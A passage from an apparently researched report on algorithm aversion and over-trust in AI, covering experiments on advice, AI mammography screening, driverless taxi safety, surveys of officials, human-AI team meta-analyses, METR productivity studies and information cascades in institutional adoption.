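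Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, compares people who only judge advice with people who have to decide whether to take it. Those who only judged showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. The preference was weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives. For example, people might rate an AI-written health plan as highly as one from a human adviser and still be less willing to follow it.

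This could mislead an institution that gauges staff opinion before buying software. Staff who watch a demonstration are bystanders, and their approval may not last once they have to act on the software's advice about a real patient. Managers who never use the tool may also be more comfortable with it than the staff who do.

### Five reasons for refusing

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists five main mechanisms behind the preference for humans over algorithms. Some are mistakes about how well algorithms perform, and others are unrelated to performance.

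People may want to choose for themselves. Someone who enjoys planning a holiday loses part of the pleasure by handing the planning to an app, and a retiree may prefer to pick investments even if the returns are lower. Neither is making a mistake if they know what they are giving up. The argument is much weaker for officials, because the claimant bears the harm when a caseworker rejects helpful AI for the enjoyment of exercising judgment. Sunstein and Gaffe speculate that people who find decisions stressful will be glad to hand them over.

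Moral discomfort is another reason. Many people dislike the idea of an algorithm deciding who gets bail or asylum, or how to treat a critically ill patient. If algorithms are more accurate in such cases, people resist them most where errors do the most harm, which Sunstein and Gaffe call the "tragedy of algorithm aversion". They suggest that good data on performance might change people's minds. Such data might persuade people who suspect that the algorithm overlooks something, but not those whose objection is about accountability.

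Experts often believe they have knowledge that an algorithm lacks, and some of them are right. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges but the best 10% outperformed it. However, far more than 10% of judges may think they are in that top group. Sunstein and Gaffe also describe corporate IT staff who rejected an algorithm's recommendations because they foresaw damage elsewhere in the company's systems, which the algorithm did not take into account. A long career can give someone this kind of knowledge, but it can also give them a strong motive to deny that software could replace it.

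People also resist algorithms because they don't know why they work. A program can predict better than someone's friends which jokes that person will like, because it compares the person's ratings with those of many people who share their taste. People become more willing to use the program once they know this. But Sunstein and Gaffe warn that an explanation may also make people more willing to overrule an algorithm, because they feel they understand it.

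The last mechanism is that people forgive human errors more easily than machine errors, as the forecasting experiments suggest. Part of the reason may be that people can stop using optional software after it makes a mistake, whereas a patient whose doctor gets one diagnosis wrong will still need a doctor next month and may have no choice but to forgive.

An algorithm can also help someone other than the person it advises. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss a study of ride-hailing drivers who ignored recommendations about where to wait, especially when the advice conflicted with their experience or with what other drivers were doing. The algorithm was designed to make the best use of the drivers as a group, so an individual driver may have earned more by ignoring it. Managers who see staff reject a tool should check whose results it improves before blaming algorithm aversion.

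### How to make people more willing

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms. The average effect was 0.23, which can be read like Cohen's *d*. About 56% of the time, a person who received one of these treatments would be more favourable to the algorithm than a person who did not. Changes to the setting where people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The most promising ideas included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

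Neither idea requires the algorithm to be good. An agency could truthfully tell caseworkers that thousands of others had found a fraud detector useful, even if nobody had checked whether its flags were correct. This would probably lead caseworkers to accept more of the detector's advice, right or wrong, which would do harm if it was often wrong when it disagreed with them.

Giving people some control over the result can also reduce aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) examines letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly instead of making them accept or reject the forecasts. This fits people's wish for agency, and tightly limiting the adjustments keeps most of the algorithm's accuracy. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, repeated the test with online participants and only partly confirmed the earlier findings. They also let people influence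 how the model was built. According to Sunstein and Gaffe, letting people choose the training algorithm reduced aversion about as much as letting them adjust the output.

Another approach is to correct the belief that algorithms can't learn. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that this belief leads consumers to avoid algorithms that have erred, and that drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn makes them more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports that even a "learning" label increased use, in five experiments on financial and health tasks with 1,167 participants. But the label has to be true. If a hospital's software stays fixed until the maker updates it, a doctor who expects it to learn from last week's error would be trusting it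 for a bad reason.

### Breast screening in Sweden and elsewhere

Organisations also pass up useful algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. Better-run firms may both forecast well and buy better tools, so the survey can't show how much the other firms lost by not using algorithms. A randomised trial can measure that kind of loss, and there is now a large one in breast screening.

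Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. Researchers there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard arrangement or to one in which AI scored each scan for risk, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the full results. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% under the standard arrangement, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that the AI arrangement required 44% fewer readings.

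These percentages are the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers at screening, and doctors diagnosed another 82 before the next one. Without it, the figures were 262 and 93. Some cancers found at screening grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding more of them raises the percentage without helping anyone. Even if all 76 extra cancers were of this kind, and AI had not reduced the number diagnosed between screenings, the percentage would still have risen to 78%.

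The rate of cancers found between screenings is a better measure of benefit, because these are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. A programme with plenty of radiologists could reasonably want more evidence that women benefit. A programme that is short of radiologists has a stronger case for adoption, since the trial indicates that AI can cut their reading by nearly half without making screening noticeably worse.

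Screening programmes have responded differently. The Capital Region of Denmark introduced AI into its screening in November 2021, years before the full Swedish results. In February 2025, after the Swedish interim results appeared, the British government announced its own trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites.

There are good reasons to run a second trial, though doing so can look like aversion. The Swedish researchers tested one product in one country's programme, and the software might do worse with other scanners or less experienced radiologists. It may also have done poorly for groups of women who were too rare in the trial to affect the average much. Hospitals need to know who is liable if the software gives a scan a low score, so only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist misses a tumour. They also have to keep radiologists skilled enough to notice the software's mistakes,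 given the evidence that clinicians became worse at finding tumours unaided after a few months with AI.

None of these reasons justifies waiting indefinitely. The trial found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI. If the same were true elsewhere, a programme that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,400 more cancers at screening for each year it delayed. An unknown share of them would be harmless, and doctors would find many of the others later. A programme is being careful if it has named the result it is waiting for and is collecting the data. If it keeps asking for new evidence about AI but never checks how many cancers its own radiologists miss, bias is a more likely explanation for the delay.

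### Driverless taxis

The safety record of driverless taxis is easier to compare with that of human drivers, because police and insurers already count crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Waymo's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, using data up to September 2025.

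Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal safety regulator. Deaths are still too rare to compare. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the safety of a rival's cars if they use different sensors and software.

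Public opinion was far less favourable. In an American Automobile Association survey of US drivers published in February 2025, 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them and 61% said they would be afraid. Most Americans lived far from any driverless taxi service at the time, so few can have rejected the technology after watching it work, as the forecasters in the experiments did. They were more likely to have heard about it through news reports, which cover crashes but not the millions of uneventful miles. Officials can also react to a single visible failure. California suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

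Some legal barriers have little to do with anyone's view of the evidence. A New York State rule that predates driverless cars required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. When New York City first allowed Waymo to test in August 2025, the permit covered up to eight cars, each with a trained person at the wheel. Lawmakers who leave such a rule in place may distrust the cars, want to protect taxi drivers' jobs, or just not have got round to changing it.

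Some caution is also reasonable. Waymo built its early record mainly in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, which see little or no snow. A good average can also hide a particular weakness. Austin's school district reported in late 2025 that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times. Parents could reasonably object to that even if the cars were safer overall. Responsibility was also unsettled. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Taxi drivers also bear much of the cost of a change that makes passengers and pedestrians safer.

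A city can deal with most of these objections without a ban, for instance by starting in good weather, requiring the company to fix how its cars behave around school buses, and holding it responsible for traffic offences. A demand for proof on the city's own streets is harder to satisfy. If New York's eight test cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need more than 400 years to cover 127 million miles. A trial of that size can show faults in how the cars handle local traffic, but the city would have to rely on results from elsewhere or allow many more cars to get evidence on serious crashes.

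## How do these biases affect the decision to approve a system?

An official who approves driverless taxis for a city may never ride in one, and a manager who buys X-ray software for a hospital will not read scans with it. They judge a system mainly from demonstrations, average scores and other people's opinions. Most experiments on trust in AI instead test how people respond to its advice on a single case.

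### What an approver has to go on

A radiologist who uses a tool every day sees some of its mistakes and can become more careful, but a manager who sees only the tool's average score doesn't get that warning. The manager also has less reason to look for mistakes, because patients benefit when the tool finds a tumour and are harmed when it misses one, while staff do any extra work.

Approvers and users may also care about different things. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) separate an organisation's choice to buy a tool from a worker's choice to use it. They looked at ten papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten discussed problems with data, five discussed a lack of governance and regulation, and four discussed savings in money or time. The 16 people they interviewed, in medicine, law, journalism and public services, talked about mistakes they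 could not explain, liability, and knowledge of individual patients that a model lacks. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these concerns are, but they suggest how an organisation can buy a tool that its staff don't use.

Researchers have seldom observed institutions approving AI. The study of NHS purchasing is an exception. It found that some panel members doubted their own ability to compare the bids, but this doesn't prove that they chose badly. Surveys have measured which uses of AI officials and the public say they support. Experiments have measured how people misjudge the benefits of AI, but the participants were mostly software developers, students and online volunteers. The claim that the same misjudgments lead institutions to approve the wrong systems is an inference. Panel members' mistakes could cancel out if they differed, but members who have all watched the same demonstration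 are likely to share a mistake.

### Which uses people say they would approve

Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed a representative sample of 690 US local officials in October 2020 about nine uses of AI. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, varied widely. It was 45 points for planning for natural disasters, 38 for monitoring military targets, 20 for surveillance of criminal suspects with facial recognition and other means, and 18 for responding to emergency calls. It was negative for the use of military force (−12), choosing and promoting local officials like the respondents themselves (−25), general monitoring of civilians (−27) and decisions about prison sentences (−32).

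The officials were asked about types of use, with no product or error rate to judge, so their support is not in itself over-trust. But many of them had a view before they saw evidence about a particular system, and that view could affect how much evidence they later ask for.

Officials who reported more experience with AI were more supportive of several uses. The measure of experience included music and film recommendation services, and a good film recommendation is not evidence that software can handle emergency calls. Officials who worried about bias in algorithms were less supportive of all nine uses. These are correlations, so experience may make people more supportive, or people who like technology may both use AI more and approve of it more.

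Horowitz and Kahn also asked whether the officials would ride in a self-driving car. About half supported the technology as much as they were willing to use it, 39% supported it more, and 10% supported it less. This fits the idea that people accept a risk more easily when others bear it. Horowitz and Kahn suggest another explanation, that some officials were trying to keep an open mind as regulators while doubting that the cars were ready.

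A similar gap exists among the public. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) gave 1,008 US adults descriptions of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, social media moderation and police surveillance. The descriptions varied at random in how independently the AI acted, how often it was right (85%, 90% or 99% of the time) and who regulated it. People rated their support for each use and their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 100, support exceeded trust by about 5 points in every area, with the largest gap (5.9) for police surveillance.

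That is only a fifth of a point on the five-point scale people used, and it can be sensible to support something one doesn't fully trust if the alternative is worse. The weak response to performance is more worrying. Support rose by about 0.4 points out of five when accuracy rose from 85% to 99%, and by about 0.1 when it rose from 85% to 90%. Support was also about 0.15 points higher when the description was of police surveillance instead of cars. All the features in the descriptions together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in support. Some of the rest is noise, but an approver who reacted this way would not distinguish sharply between a good system and a poor one.

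Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people support AI. The results point to fear of missing out, optimism about future safeguards, and beliefs that AI is efficient and does more good than harm. But these factors were related to trust in almost the same way as to support, so they can't easily explain why support is higher than trust. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not study this gap directly.

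### Whether a person with AI beats both

Someone who doubts both the staff and the software may still approve the software because they assume the two together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested that assumption with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 on a measure that can be read like Cohen's *d*. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

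In one of the experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. An approver who saw only the rise from 55% to 69% would think the arrangement was a success and would not learn that the AI did better without the people. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

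The wider results follow this pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Under the accuracy formula for advice, a person improves on the AI only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they reject of its right ones. This is hard for someone who is usually wrong when they disagree with the AI.

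Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They had AI agents find the studies and extract the figures. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35).

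The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Nine out of ten published results therefore don't show whether the person added anything. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Results differed greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular hospital or benefits office.

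Two other recent studies looked for better ways to combine people and AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports 69.3% accuracy for a combination and 68.9% for AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's stated confidence did not help identify those questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which used 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, groups of people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items. Sending each item to the people or the AI, whichever would answer it correctly, would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the methods the researchers tried achieved this consistently, and people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

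People and AI together sometimes do better than either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment on ordering stock in which a conventional optimisation program made the first recommendation. People who also saw a language model's proposal before deciding scored about 10% higher than the better of people without the language model and the language model without people. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results in experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

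The right comparison depends on which options the institution has. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI cannot be used alone, and the average gain over unaided people is a point in favor of using it. If the institution could use either alone, it needs the scores for the person, the AI and the two together. These experiments give approvers little reason to assume that having a person check each output will make the results more accurate than the AI's own, though they may find the check reassuring.

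### Gains that people feel

Managers often ask staff who have tried a new tool whether it saved them time. In early 2025 the answer could be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, established software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI tools for.

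Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

With so few programmers, the true slowdown could have been between 2% and 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they reported. Experts who had not done the work were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. Both groups had read a detailed account of the projects and the programmers' experience. An institution that asks outside experts to forecast a tool's benefits relies on similar judgment. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown itself to other settings or later tools, since these programmers knew their projects unusually well.

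The tools soon improved. METR (2026) reports that in a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the original programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most.

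METR (2026) also asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much they thought they had gained from using AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard that their project could do without. METR's own staff reported the smallest increases in value. They may have been more accurate because they knew how wrong the earlier programmers had been, or they may have overcorrected. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

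By late 2026 there was stronger evidence of real gains, at least in AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

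METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, which makes both models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with different analyses of the benchmarks giving figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

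A manager who rejects coding tools now because of the 2025 slowdown is probably under-trusting them, while one who budgets for staff to work three times as fast is probably over-trusting them. When METR reported on the survey, the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared felt and measured gains in the same people, so it is unknown whether people have become better at judging their own gains. METR suggests that managers might give more accurate estimates than the people who use the tools, but it has not tested this.

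### Counting activity instead of results

Even accurate measurements can mislead an approver if they measure the wrong thing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar programmers who had not. The number of saved code changes rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, and the cumulative rise reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

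MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that a 180% increase in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, which are versions that programmers publish for others to use. More new apps appeared in app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match. A manager who judged AI coding tools by coding activity would see an effect six times as large as a manager who counted releases.

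Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one adds little without more of the other. Suppose that coding and the remaining human work start out equally important in a standard economic model with this elasticity. If coding increases by 180% and the human work stays the same, total output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%.

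The study has limits that could make the tools look worse than they are. It covers public projects but not companies' internal software (Quartz, 2026). Code can also take months to reach users, and agents that work on their own only became widely available in mid-2025, so some of the missing releases may just be late.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) fills part of this gap with data from 718 firms. In these firms too, AI made coding more productive without an equal increase in finished software. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews of new code took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. This suggests that the agents moved some of the work from the people who write code to the people who check it.

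Neither study tested whether managers mistake activity for value, so the lesson for approvers is an inference. But the mistake would be easy to make, because activity is quicker to measure than value. If fraud-detection software triples the number of claims a benefits agency flags, the agency can report that within a week. But if it has the same number of investigators, it may not uncover any more fraud, and innocent claimants may wait longer to be cleared.

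### Blame for a machine's mistake

Approvers can also trust a system too little, or refuse one they believe would help. If an official approves a system that fails, people can trace the harm back to the approval. If the official refuses a system that would have prevented harm, the victims probably won't know that it could have helped them. Suppose a tool would prevent 100 wrong decisions a year and cause 20 new ones. Approving it would mean 80 fewer wrong decisions a year, but an official who expects blame only for the 20 has a reason to refuse. Such a refusal looks like under-trust even if the official has judged the tool's accuracy correctly.

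The closest experiment to this situation concerns an office worker. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee could get help with a report from an AI tool or a senior analyst, and had seen which of the two other people at the firm usually chose. In every version of the story the client was unhappy with the report. The participants then rated the employee's regret on a five-point scale. Combining the paper's figures for stories about colleagues and about a manager gives these averages:

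| | Others usually ask an analyst | Others usually use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee used AI | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Employee asked the analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

In the paper's statistical model, using AI added 0.89 points of regret and going against what others did added 0.25. Regret after using AI was lower when others also used it, but still higher than after asking the analyst. Whether the employee had watched colleagues or a manager made no significant difference. Earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, which Kornowicz and colleagues cite, found that what others do had a stronger influence, enough to reverse the aversion to AI.

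Blame may explain part of the difference. Kornowicz and colleagues report that people blamed technology less than they blamed humans, which leaves more of the responsibility with whoever chose to use it. An employee who asks a senior analyst can say that the analyst should have known better. One of the public-sector specialists interviewed by Yu and colleagues said that when a person makes a mistake, an organisation can say that someone failed to take enough care, but an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain.

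Fear of blame can also encourage approval. Kornowicz and colleagues cite research suggesting that some decision-makers delegate to algorithms to avoid blame. A head of department might rather say that the software selected a family for investigation than defend a caseworker's judgment. The fear of blame could push an official either way, probably depending on whether the public, the courts and the official's superiors would accept the software as an excuse.

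Participants in the experiment did not approve a system or choose between the AI and the analyst, because that choice was already fixed in the story. The experiment also covered only failures, so it could not measure regret over a missed benefit. Its results still suggest that an official would find it safer to approve AI once others have done so. They give less support to the idea that refusing then becomes risky, since employees who asked the analyst felt almost the same regret whether or not everyone else was using AI.

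## Why do organisations adopt AI when others do?

Organisations also copy one another for reasons other than fear of blame. A hospital that buys the same X-ray software as its neighbours may take their purchases as evidence that the software works, or it may worry about looking backward without it. An outsider can't tell from the purchases which reason applied, but only the first concerns whether the software will help patients.

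### Four reasons to follow

A hospital may buy AI software that other hospitals have bought because it thinks they know something about the software. If they tested it before buying, their purchases are evidence in its favour. A hospital that wants to learn in this way should pay most attention to hospitals with similar patients and scanners, including distant ones it doesn't compete with. It should lose interest in their purchases if it finds out that none of them tested the software.

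A company may instead adopt AI because it fears losing customers to rivals that use it. If so, only adoption by companies in its own market should affect its decision, however similar other companies are. Adoption by others should not affect a company without competitors, or a tax authority, since taxpayers can't switch to another one.

Organisations also imitate to look respectable. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) traces this idea to the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. In their 1983 account, organisations copy what is common among their peers to gain legitimacy and reduce uncertainty, whether or not it is working. Such imitation should depend on how many peers have a system and very little on their results. It should be strongest where it is hard to measure how well an organisation does its job. An organisation that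 mainly wants to look modern might buy a system, announce the purchase and hardly use it.

Organisations sometimes adopt AI at the same time without copying one another, because investors, vendors or political superiors are pushing them all. The 66 hospital organisations in the NHS chest programme drew on the same national fund, and each had to use whatever its regional panel chose, though their adoption might look like imitation. If outside pressure drives adoption, adoption should begin when the money or the order arrives and slow down when the pressure stops.

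### How two trials can decide for everyone

Copying can spread a mistake even if every organisation is sensible and only wants to learn. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen through an information cascade, a run of identical choices in which later deciders follow earlier ones and ignore their own evidence.

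Suppose hospitals decide one after another whether to buy software that is equally likely to be useful or useless. Each runs a small trial, which gives the right answer two times in three. Each can see what earlier hospitals chose, but not their trial results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a hospital follows its own trial.

The first hospital has only its own trial to go on, so it buys the software if the trial went well. The second can infer from the purchase that the first trial went well, and it buys too if its own trial went well. If its own trial went badly, there is one good result and one bad, so it follows its own trial and refuses.

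After two purchases, the third hospital will buy regardless of its own trial's result, because even a bad result leaves two good trials against one. The fourth hospital therefore learns nothing from the third one's choice. It is in the same position, as is every later hospital, so after a hundred purchases the buyers are still relying on the first two trials.

The chance of a universal mistake can be worked out from pairs of hospitals. Two trials are both right in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases and both wrong in 1/9. In the other 4/9 they disagree, the two choices cancel out, and the next hospital starts afresh. One choice takes over as soon as a pair agrees, and a pair is four times as likely to agree on the right choice as on the wrong one. The chance that everyone settles on the wrong choice is therefore

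1 / (1 + 2²) = 20%

The 2 is the odds that a trial is right (two to one), and the exponent is the lead one choice needs before every later hospital copies it. Adding more hospitals doesn't reduce the risk, because by the tenth there is a 98% chance that hospitals are already copying one choice.

Each hospital still does better by copying than by relying on its own trial, which would be wrong a third of the time. But copying leaves most of the trial results unused, so the hospitals are only about as reliable as a majority vote of five trials. If 101 hospitals pooled their results and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

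| Each trial is right | One hospital alone is wrong | Everyone copies the wrong choice | A majority of 101 pooled trials is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| 67% of the time | 33% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 90% of the time | 10% | 1.2% | practically never |

Copying is most dangerous when the evidence behind it is weak. If each hospital's trial is right 55% of the time, hospitals that copy each other are almost as likely to all make the wrong choice as a single hospital relying on its own trial is, even though a hundred purchases look far more convincing than one.

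In the 1992 version of the model, people whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin. People who choose later can then infer less from these choices, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 20% to 28.6%.

Real organisations differ from these hospitals in ways that could make cascades less or more likely. The experiments on advice found that people usually give others' opinions too little weight. If the hospitals followed their own trials until one choice was three ahead, the chance of a universal mistake would fall to 1/(1 + 2³), or 11%. A hospital that follows its own trial regardless of the others is more likely to be wrong itself, but its choice gives later hospitals some information. However, a universal mistake becomes more likely if every hospital judges the software from the same vendor's demonstration.

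### When everyone refuses

The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If the software is useful but the first two hospitals' trials go badly, both refuse it. The third then refuses regardless of its own trial's result, and so do all the rest. The chance that every hospital refuses a useful system is 20%, the same as the chance that they all adopt a useless one.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of people copying both refusals and adoptions. Patients waiting for a transplant turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. Surgical fads spread when doctors relied on what their colleagues were doing. Professionals with money at stake may do no better. In field experiments at the Chicago Board of Trade, investors followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information.

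Mass refusal of AI probably starts less easily than mass adoption, because hospitals are more likely to announce a purchase than a refusal, and a hospital without the software may not have decided yet. But mass refusal could last longer, because a hospital can find out that a tool it bought is useless by measuring the results, and it has no such results to show that a tool it refused would have been useful.

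Both kinds of cascade are fragile because they rest on little evidence. Suppose a newly published trial, as reliable as a hospital's own, contradicts the majority and cuts its lead from two to one. If the next hospital's trial also contradicts the majority, its evidence is evenly balanced, so it follows its own trial again. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity caused by punishment or a wish to conform, which a small shock can't break. A published trial might therefore change the minds of hospitals that copied to learn, but have little effect on those that wanted to look respectable or were following orders.

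### What firms do when they hear about competitors

Firms in the same industry may all buy AI in the same year because they copy one another or because a good product has just become cheap, and it is hard to tell which from adoption figures alone. To test for copying, economists have given a random half of the firms in a survey accurate figures about their competitors.

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms estimated what share of companies of their size and sector used AI or robotics. The researchers then told half of them the true share, based on the previous year's survey. Firms that did not receive the figure had underestimated the share by 24.6 percentage points on average.

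The information led firms to expect that 27.4% of their competitors would use these technologies by 2027, rather than 19.3%. It also raised the share of firms that planned to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. It had no statistically significant effect on the share that planned to use AI, which rose by 2.1 percentage points for predictive AI and fell by 0.2 points for generative AI.

The experiment could not rule out increases of up to 7.4 and 5.1 points, so it doesn't show that firms ignore their competitors' use of AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms may respond more cautiously to AI because many users are still only experimenting with it. The figure given to firms also combined AI with robotics, so a manufacturer could have taken it as news about robots.

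Baumann, Cullen and colleagues studied AI alone in *Innovation without borders*. Their experiment, in late 2025, covered 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries. They told half the firms what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. On average, firms had underestimated the domestic share by 14 percentage points and the foreign share by 7. Firms that received the figures planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next 12 months to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others.

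Firms had been wrong about the shares of domestic and foreign competitors investing in AI by different amounts, which allowed the researchers to separate the effects of the two expectations. For each extra percentage point in the share of domestic competitors that a firm expected to invest in AI, it planned to put another 0.57 percentage points of its own investment into AI. Expectations about foreign competitors had no statistically significant effect.

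These results are compatible with the Italian ones. The Italian firms said only whether they would use AI, not how much they would spend on it. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant effect on whether firms planned to invest anything in AI. Even without the information, 78% of firms planned to invest something, so the information had more room to change how much firms planned to invest than whether they would invest at all.

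Both learning and competition could explain why firms followed domestic competitors. A Portuguese builder loses few contracts to German builders, so it has little competitive reason to copy them, but it may also think that conditions in Germany are too different for those builders' choices to be informative. Firms that copy others to appear legitimate would also follow domestic competitors if they compare themselves mainly with firms in their own country. Neither experiment tested for this motive.

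If competition is the reason, firms should react more in markets with many rivals than in markets dominated by a few. The European firms did, with an effect of 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones. But Baumann and colleagues warn that the 0.80 estimate may be unreliable, because the information had too weak an effect on those firms' expectations. In Italy, the effect on plans for robots was, if anything, larger in concentrated markets, though the difference could be due to chance. Because firms with little competition still reacted, Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must play some part. How much competition and learning each contribute is still unknown.

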